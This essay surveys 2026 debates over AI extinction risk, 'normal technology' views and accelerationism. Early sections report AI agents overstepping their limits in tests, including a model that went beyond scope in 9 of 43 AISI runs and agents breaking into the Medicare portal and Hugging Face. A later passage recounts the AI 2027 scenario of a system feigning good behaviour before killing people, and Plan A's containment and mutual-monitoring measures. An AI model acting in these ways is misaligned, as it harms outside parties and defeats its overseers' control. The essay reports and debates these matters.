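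The UK government's AI Security Institute saw such behaviour much more often in one test. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate in Anthropic's own search was tiny, but only about 9.2 million of the transcripts it covered showed even possible signs of internet access, so most gave a model no comparable opportunity.

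By the end of September a US Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on "Rogue AI". METR's president, Chris Painter (2026), testified about AI agent incidents and told senators that they needed reliable facts about how AI systems had behaved.

In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) draws the opposite lesson from an OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal. Korman thinks the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse. A properly sealed test environment would have prevented Anthropic's four break-ins, but it would not have changed what the models tried to do, which is what the argument about goals depends on. Still, the four cases fall well short of the feared catastrophe. The models were overzealous about a task people had given them, and nothing in the cases suggests a lasting aim of their own or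 an ability to resist people who had noticed them.

METR twice reviewed Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

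METR found the present risk low both times, as sceptics can fairly point out. But that finding depends on a weakness that Anthropic is working quickly to remove, so it offers little reassurance about the models of 2027 or 2028.

### Competition, and a loss that nobody can undo

A company that stops to check its models carefully may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and a country that restrains its companies may fall behind a rival. The employees who signed July's letter made the same point.

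Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that writers about existential risk underestimate people's capacity to resist. Jedlička mainly criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any machine seizing power. Jedlička objects that these scenarios include every kind of feedback that makes matters worse but omit the kinds that would hold the process back, such as protest and political conflict.

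The same objection applies to the premise about competition, since voters and workers can push back when investors push companies to go faster. But Jedlička also describes how a belief can come true because people act on it, as when customers who expect a bank to fail all withdraw their money. A government convinced that its rival is racing has a reason to race. Resistance may also be strong in one country and weak in another, in which case the race would continue where resistance is weak.

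With most technologies, people learn from accidents, as when engineers study a crashed aircraft and change the next one. Those who put extinction first share Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would allow no second attempt. The best example Hinton can offer of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligent system behaves well until researchers think they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Alexander had written that he would like to read Pinker's sentences back to him on a stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each. Pinker quoted this ending under the same words.

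Pinker's ridicule is partly fair, because each detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely. But the premise requires only that one of many scenarios could happen, so he can't refute it by making fun of one. Alexander also can't show that a scenario could happen just by imagining it in detail.

### What a modest probability justifies

With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. That figure excludes everyone who might have been born later. Bengio has said that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable.

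Pinker dismisses Alexander's estimates as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). Alexander can at least show that many researchers share his concern. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for research on AI safety.

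The survey is good evidence that the worry isn't confined to companies or to a fringe, but poor evidence that 10% is about right, because machine learning experts have no record of forecasting events like this one. The same ignorance counts against anyone who is sure that the chance is close to zero. Alexander's case for caution would hold even if his figure were several times too high, but not if it had no basis. People can imagine many ways for the world to end, and the arithmetic alone would give all of them priority, so the first four premises have to show that AI is a more serious candidate than most.

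### Why they warn bluntly, and what they want done

Many in this camp defend bluntness first as a matter of honesty. They argue that someone who thinks a product may kill everyone but publicly calls it "transformative" is misleading the people at risk. Coxon wrote in his resignation letter that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Alexander supports the second claim, pointing out that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, and that several heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

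Some also think that speaking plainly about the danger works. Soares has argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who sounds embarrassed about the danger teaches them that it isn't serious. There is some support for this in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, an essay hostile to the movement, in which Duncan (2026) guesses that readers who had only recently heard of the worry probably learned of it through Coxon's letter. But the letter may have drawn attention without persuading people, and experiments on persuasion are a better test than one famous resignation.

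People who put extinction risk first disagree about what it obliges people to do. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, ideally while telling others to stop too. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander favours a global pause but opposes campaigning mainly or only for people to stop on their own. Mowshowitz thinks the practical difference between their positions is smaller than it looks.

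The policies follow fairly directly from the premises. If developers can't tell what goals a model has, outsiders should test it before release, and perhaps before the company uses it internally. If progress could speed up suddenly, governments need the legal power to pause it before an emergency. If competition prevents caution, the main rivals have to agree on limits that each can verify. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban, but most of the others would allow development under such rules. Robbins, in a parody written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, points out that even Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

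### Plan A: a future worth slowing down for

Critics often describe people who fear extinction as having nothing to offer except fear. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group led by Kokotajlo that had published *AI 2027*, tried to supply the missing half. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a scenario that its authors present as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan on his blog in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Its main steps are these:

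- In the late 2020s the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect.
- From the early 2030s companies train more capable models under a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling together, and everyone in the world can use the resulting AI.
- In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the greatest human geniuses, and set large numbers of these AIs to work on alignment and other problems.
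- Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Humans continue to decide ordinary policy, and superintelligence follows.

The plan doesn't require either government to trust the other. By its estimates, inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and a country training a dangerous AI on the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan also doesn't require the genius-level AIs to be trustworthy. They stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. The plan calls for a pause before a superintelligence exists because nobody expects these safeguards to contain one.

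The authors also worry about going too slowly. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse, and New START, the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a few hidden computers. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to other threats that AI might help counter, such as engineered pandemics.

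In this scenario, people live very well during the pause. AI takes most white-collar jobs, but the economy grows by double-digit and then triple-digit percentages each year. The United States pays every person a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. A cure for cancer arrives by 2035. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Alexander claims that the economy would grow faster even with the pause than accelerationists imagine it growing without one. That is only true if AI is as powerful as he expects, which the warning of extinction also assumes.

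The politics may be the least believable part of the scenario. Alexander admits that the United States makes only good decisions in it, though other countries behave realistically. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why an American government this alarmed would leave AI in private hands instead of taking over the companies.

A more basic objection is that the preparations would be wrong if progress is slow. Alexander dismisses this, writing that if all AI brings in the 2040s is a few clever inventions, he is "wrong about everything" and "none of this really matters". One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected by quoting a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the two futures call for conflicting policies. Keeping powerful AI in few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but with a normal technology it would concentrate markets and power.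 Making AI widely available would spread markets and power, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. Another reader worried about what else officials might do with the powers they would use to hunt for illegal data centres.

The objection is strong. If Plan A were mistaken, it would leave two governments in control of the world's most advanced chips for no good reason, which is much worse than "none of this really matters".

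One sceptic in the same discussion offered to support some international agreements if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10%, pushed unemployment above 20% through job losses, or posed a far graver security threat than any so far. People who expect a sudden acceleration would think waiting for these signs left too little time to act. They think the whole transition could take a year or two, and the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop. Governments could develop that technology now and wait for stronger evidence before capping AI capability. If progress then turned out to be slow, they would have wasted some money, and they would still have to be prevented from misusing the technology.

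## The case that both doom and utopia mislead

Predictions of extinction and of abundance both assume that AI will soon be immensely powerful. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that people should call frontier AI "super intelligence", and that whoever wins it "wins". He was promoting a race with a word that Bostrom had made famous as a warning. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, calls both the panic about rogue machines and the utopian hype "broken metaphors" that misdirect public concern.

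Critical scholars such as Bender and Gebru think talk of godlike machines exaggerates what AI can do and helps the companies that sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject predictions of both doom and utopia, but they are more impressed by the technology. They compare it with the Industrial Revolution, expect the change to take decades, and see no need for drastic government intervention.

### Inflated powers and neglected harms

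Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, think the trouble begins with the name "artificial intelligence", which they see as a marketing term that invites hype. Researchers coined it in the 1950s partly to attract funding for a summer workshop. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) build on this criticism in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, pointing out that people use the term for chatbots, small statistical programs, data centres and machines that don't exist, and often switch between these meanings without noticing.

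Luccioni and LaCroix's best example concerns the climate. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that the world would be using a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, but that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate modelling and wildlife monitoring are mainly small predictive ones. The boom in data centres serves large language models, which need far more energy and have shown little use for the climate. Because both are called "AI", people can use the achievements of the small programs to excuse the pollution from the large ones.

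Luccioni and LaCroix think warnings of doom help the industry too. Sociologists call it a moral panic when public outrage far exceeds the real threat, usually after politicians and the press have turned on some marginal group. In the AI version, they say, the executives who sell the technology spread the alarm, and the public fears an imaginary version of their product. A warning that the product could end civilisation also advertises its power. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that these executives present themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

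This account gets the history partly wrong. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and many academics without company ties share the worry. More plausibly, executives exploit a fear they didn't create. Even if companies profit from that fear, that doesn't show it's mistaken.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, makes a milder criticism. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how longtermists reason about them. It argues that once people treat superintelligence as inevitable, they debate how to align it and stop asking what kinds of AI the public wants and who should build them. It also questions longtermists' use of probabilities. A survey about superintelligence collects only opinions, unlike repeated coin tosses, which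 can establish the chance of heads. Multiplying a 1% chance of extinction by the countless people who might live in the future then gives a result that outweighs any harm to people alive today, and the calculation leaves out rights and dignity because they are hard to quantify.

Part of this objection does not apply to the simpler argument for putting extinction first, which counts only people now alive. The doubt about where the 1% figure comes from applies to both versions of the argument.

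Loi and colleagues also describe a slower route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and governments therefore can't deal with a threat to everyone's survival. If they are right, protecting human rights today also provides some protection against extinction. They suspect longtermists neglect such routes because modeling them is hard, though they concede that the point needs more research.

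Meanwhile, AlgorithmWatch works on harms it can document. It develops methods for assessing how a system affects people's fundamental rights. It also studied chatbots around elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that their safeguards against misinformation failed to recognise regional candidates.

### The distraction argument

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract from such harms. Gebru, for instance, told a conference in June 2023 that the warnings were a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected statements like this from the press and turned them into an explicit argument:

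1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion is a form of the crowding-out hypothesis, the claim that attention to extinction reduces attention to AI's present harms or economic impact. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each alleged effect occurs and whether extinction talk causes it.

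| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does extinction talk cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023 | No evidence. ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the fear |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly. They are prominent, but academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 extinction statement | Unlikely. Tobacco and energy executives had similar influence, and they usually played risks down |
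| Companies steer discussion to the future | Little evidence. In 2024 Google's chief executive publicly called its image generator's biased pictures "unacceptable" | Doubtful. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company kept staff from alerting regulators to safety risks |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and other fake content | No. The same governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk |

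They also doubt the second premise, because attention isn't a fixed quantity. Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew in 2023 while extinction was in the headlines, and AI ethics organisations kept their funding. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about superintelligence.

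Their causal point is sound, because the critics mostly show that two things happened at the same time, and ChatGPT's release is an obvious common cause. Other parts of their argument are weaker. The OpenAI complaint proves little, since a company can silence its employees about safety and still prefer to talk about the distant future in public. The evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and American states have since passed laws on frontier models. Risto Uuk, one of the team, works for FLI, which organised the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

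Experiments can test whether an extinction headline makes a reader care less about biased software, but the critics' best reply is that institutions must choose between priorities even if readers can worry about both. Foundations have limited budgets, and legislative committees can hold only so many hearings. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes the related argument that the more urgent harms should come first because researchers' resources are limited.

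Loi and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy, which has put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment. In 2022 its technology fellowship placed a fellow, Max Katz, with the American senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues also argue that the competition for money is unfair, because a funder who multiplies small probabilities by enormous numbers of future people will always favor work on extinction risk, whatever the evidence about present harms.

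Luccioni and LaCroix make a similar argument about expertise. If people see AI as an unprecedented technical threat, they naturally turn to the engineers who build it for advice, and disputes over energy, infrastructure and working conditions start to look like engineering problems that voters needn't discuss.

This reply is much stronger than the claim about individual minds, because money and committee time are limited. However, the examples show influence without showing that other concerns lost money or attention as a result. If nobody at Open Philanthropy had feared extinction, the $336 million might have gone to global health rather than to people who audit biased software. Loi and colleagues don't show what Katz advised or what the senators would otherwise have discussed. A proper test would compare grants, appointments and hearings before and after 2023.

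### The capture argument

Regulatory capture is an industry's shaping of regulation to serve its own interests. Critics also argue that extinction warnings make it easier:

1. Warnings of catastrophe support special rules for AI, such as licences, thresholds based on computing power, and costly compliance procedures.
2. The largest labs can bear these costs more easily than small companies and open-source developers can.
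3. The warnings also make the labs' own experts seem the right people to advise on the rules.
4. Therefore extinction warnings help the largest labs to obtain rules that protect them from competitors.

Luccioni and LaCroix are right to say only that such rules may favour the big labs, depending on their design. Requiring a licence for every model would hurt small developers badly, but a high enough threshold of computing power would exempt them and burden only their largest rivals.

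The distraction argument is hard to reconcile with the capture argument, because in the first, executives use the fear of extinction to avoid regulation, and in the second, they use it to obtain regulation. Both could be true of a company that wants light rules for itself and heavy ones for its rivals, but critics need to say in advance which rules would count as capture, or they can treat any lobbying as proof.

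Events in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether Anthropic profits from alarm about AI, and one episode suggests that alarm can hurt the company. Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project (2026) recounts that on 12 June the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

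In July, amid talk of banning open-source AI, Huang published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Over 100 companies signed it. Anthropic did not sign, which is different from lobbying for a ban, though a ban would have removed some of its cheapest competitors. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in defending open models, since people need chips to run them.

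### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They also accept that AI's capabilities are likely to go on increasing indefinitely. They dispute how quickly a new capability changes the economy, and they divide the process into stages:

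- Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation is the development of products that apply those methods.
- Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, often after firms, laws and habits have changed.

An invention can come suddenly, but developing products and getting them widely adopted takes longer because it involves people and organisations. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity's effect was still barely visible in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from simply installing electric power. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised their workers.

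Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The company Epic supplied hospitals with a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases. One of the inputs in those tests was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which showed that the doctor already suspected it.

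Learning in the real world is also slow. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes can kill people. Much of what people in an organisation know isn't written down, so an AI has to learn it on the job, sometimes separately in each firm.

Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on tests of AI's ability. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to work that machines can't yet do, and more and more jobs to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

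Narayanan and Kapoor think "superintelligence" is a confused idea, because what matters is power, the ability to change the world, and people have always gained power through their tools. People who focus on extinction risk assume that very capable systems will become powerful, and try to align them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep such systems from gaining much power, and they expect ordinary caution to help a great deal. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some quickly, for example, the owner would send it back to be fixed long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

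"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk and compares it with the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurement settled the matter. The paper suggests that research could similarly show whether the true risk from misalignment is zero. But research could also show that the risk is high, so the comparison supports studying the risk further rather than ignoring it.

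### Resilience or restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. Governments would protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, and build early-warning systems. They would help hospitals, schools and power grid operators find software flaws before attackers do. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps guard against biological weapons whether or not a terrorist uses AI.

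The alternative is nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become ever harsher. Nonproliferation would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies. If a model then leaked, people who had relied on keeping it secret would have few other defences.

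The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their economics but not their view of the dangers, and in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he asked whether AI is normal at all. They replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They pointed out that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a back door into private messages. Courts and the executive branch later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They added that programs anyone could download had found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that defenders had made good use of them.

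In the same reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for offices to reorganise. They also concede that the American government has a poor record of investing in resilience, which takes cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company.

They also accept that restricting access might help briefly, though they estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. That time could matter a great deal if defenders used it to repair software, so restricting access and strengthening defenses can work together.

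A harder problem is that resilience works only if people survive the first disaster. That is a reasonable assumption for cyberattacks and probably for most biological attacks. But people who fear a superintelligence that allows no second attempt reject that assumption, and Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to them depends on the claim that no such system is coming.

### Mueller's third narrative

In August 2026 Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argued that two stories had driven AI policy for four years. In one, AI might escape control and destroy humanity, so governments must cooperate to slow it down. In the other, AI is a race with China, so the United States must speed up alone. Mueller complains that many American officials and companies try to believe both.

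Mueller's main evidence is an executive order of 2 June. It opens by praising the government's refusal to burden innovation with regulation, but a later section asks companies to let federal agencies examine frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, yet the restrictions on Anthropic's models came ten days later. Mueller finds the same confusion in *Pacing the Frontier*, because an international effort would need China, which Anthropic wants to deny advanced chips.

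His "Narrative 3" is to let digital technology spread worldwide, subject to market discipline. People who follow it look at what companies spend and earn, which uses of AI succeed, and which predictions fail. They notice that customers choose between Chinese and American models, and that chip supply chains run through South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China. On this view, AI is one more part of the internet, and governments should treat it that way.

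Mueller is persuasive about the executive order but less so about the letter. Rival governments have often negotiated limits on weapons while trying to outbuild each other, so wanting both an advantage and an agreement isn't contradictory. His own narrative, which he calls "less ideological", is also a framing. It presents government interference as the problem and open markets as the remedy, and leaves little room for harms that don't appear in a company's accounts, such as a wrongful arrest or a polluted neighbourhood. It also depends on reports he describes as "spotty and unsystematic". Narayanan and Kapoor share his interest in observed use but want the state to do much more, including strengthening safety nets and taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

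### The forecasts against the record of 2026

The past year's evidence counts against the expectation that AI's abilities would grow slowly. The philosopher Dan Williams, who broadly sympathises with sceptics about superintelligence, sets out this evidence in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He cites two Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, one solved by AI and another, the Riemann hypothesis, proved by a mathematician working with Claude. He also cites METR's measurements of software tasks. The length of task that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need, doubled about every seven months from 2019 and has doubled every three to four months since 2024.

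In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted part of this in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay. Google had claimed that its agents built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. With three colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they agreed there was "mounting evidence" that agents could work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

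Narayanan and Kapoor suggested in their 2025 essay that progress in AI methods might itself slow, because researchers crowd around fashionable ideas and new ones struggle to gain attention. That now looks wrong, but their main thesis survives because it concerns what happens after invention. Mathematics is more like chess than medicine, since a computer can check a proof, a failed attempt hurts nobody and no hospital has to reorganise. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear AI lead in either would be stronger evidence against their view than any theorem AI proves.

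Evidence from software companies fits slow diffusion better. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan wrote that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He gave no figures, but his account is still fairer than that of Luccioni and LaCroix, who cite a study in which programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. That study tested early-2025 tools, which are much weaker than today's.

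Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 illustrates the gap between what AI can do and how it affects society. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong, which Kokotajlo conceded.

None of this settles the argument with people who fear extinction, because both sides would predict moderate gains in output for 2026. In *AI 2027*, the decisive change happens inside AI companies, when AI takes over the research. People who find that plausible would expect fairly ordinary economic figures until late in the process.

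The break-ins of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had given them a job. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that the remedies are familiar from computer security, such as giving a program no more access than it needs. But OpenAI had to apply those remedies during development, the stage Narayanan and Kapoor had told policymakers to worry about less.

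Their claim has also narrowed. In 2025 they said it would hold even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending it "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because he expects people to remain essential for the parts of a job that nobody can specify precisely.

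In September he went further and wrote that human control could break down with full recursive self-improvement, when no people are in the loop. He thinks that closed loop is a better target for regulation than computing power. Amodei's November outline for legislation has a similar aim.

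## The case for abundance and speed

People who want AI to advance faster worry mainly about the harm done by waiting. If AI will one day cure a disease, a slower pace means more people die of it first. These deaths are easy to overlook. When a drug arrives ten years late, it doesn't make the news the way a drug that kills patients does, because the people it would have saved never knew it was possible.

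In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives CRISPR as an example of a late discovery. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei suspects that scientists could make hundreds more such discoveries if they were clever enough.

### Andreessen and accelerationism

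Andreessen's October 2023 manifesto is the best-known statement of accelerationism. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) quotes him praising technology as "the engine of perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance". He believes markets and innovation form a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward forever, though Fortune (2023) pointed out that he left out centuries of market crashes.

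Andreessen's main argument for AI is that it could save lives. In a passage TechRadar quotes, he writes that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that any slowdown will cause deaths, and that letting people die by preventing such AI from existing "is a form of murder".

In medicine, Andreessen hopes for "joined human and machine intelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). That would make doctors more capable, but most people would benefit mainly as customers, through cheaper goods and better medical treatment.

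A second article in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. Any estimate of the harm caused by delay must address both questions.

### Counting the cost of a delay

Suppose AI would discover a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. If a two-year pause delays the treatment by two years, 200,000 people die whom it would have saved. Supporters of the pause have to show that it removes a risk at least as large.

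With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in 40,000 saves 200,000 lives on average. Because such a small reduction saves that many lives, a single new treatment makes a weak case for speed. But Andreessen and the AI companies expect AI to produce far more than one treatment. About 60 million people die each year, and the comparison changes if AI could prevent a large share of those deaths.

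| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Cost of a two-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 lives | 0.0025 percentage points |
| 1 million | 2 million lives | 0.025 percentage points |
| 30 million | 60 million lives | 0.75 percentage points |

In the bottom row, if a pause would remove a tenth of the risk, someone who starts with a 10% chance of extinction should wait, because the pause cuts the risk by one percentage point. With a starting risk of 1%, the cut is only a tenth of a point, which is too small to justify waiting.

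This result assumes that the pause delays the treatment by the full two years and that it reduces the risk. If companies stopped training larger models but biologists kept using the existing ones, fewer lives would be lost. If rivals kept building, or researchers learned nothing about alignment in the meantime, people would die because of the delay without any reduction in risk. The result also depends on how lives are counted. Most of the people whom medicine could save in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill every child, so the case for caution is stronger if we count years of life, and overwhelming if we include people not yet born.

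The argument is therefore stronger against a pause that achieves little than against caution in general. Andreessen's use of the word "murder" is also inconsistent, because he applies it to blocking a machine that would save lives but not to releasing one that kills people.

### What the companies promise

Amodei expects benefits on the scale of the table's bottom row, but he wants to pace AI development. Part of his reason, as he wrote in 2024, is that market forces will deliver most of the benefits unless the risks "derail everything", whereas people can greatly change how likely the risks are.

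The essay describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei guesses that it would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that over half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR. Ten times as many discoveries would then speed progress up roughly tenfold. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because animals and cells take time to grow and each experiment often depends on the last.

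Amodei worries less about clinical trials. He argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. The first mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He expects AI to lead to the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a fall of 95% or more in cancer and eventually lifespans of about 150 years, though he calls these predictions guesses.

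In the future Amodei imagines, AI makes people healthier and may help them think and concentrate better, but it also takes over much of their work. A "virtual biologist", for example, designs and directs nearly all the research. For a while, he thinks, AI might do 90% of a job and make the 10% that humans still do more valuable. In the long run, he expects AI to become so good and so cheap that human work no longer gains value this way. He thinks a basic income might be a small part of the answer, but he doesn't claim to know the rest. He worries less about whether people will find meaning, since they already enjoy plenty of things that others do better.

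In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, as robots build more robots and data centres. He expects one person to get far more done in 2030 than in 2020. He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks a much richer world will be able to afford new policies and that people will invent new work. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake. In his account, AI first makes people more capable, but its main benefit may later be greater material wealth.

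Altman's plan is to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was assuring readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it clearly wouldn't be. People who fear extinction think nobody knows how to solve alignment, the first step of the plan.

In September 2025 Altman wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might figure out how to cure cancer or tutor every student on earth. He argued that nobody would want to choose between the two, and proposed building a gigawatt of new capacity every week. Seven days later he announced Sora, an app for making AI videos, and he soon reported that people were generating far more videos than OpenAI had expected. More computing power may bring a cure closer, but companies can use it for any product that sells.

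Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, makes the strongest claim to be expanding what people can do. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, he said he wanted everyone to have a superintelligence of their own to direct. He said that others in the industry wanted AI to automate all valuable work and leave humanity on "a dole of its output".

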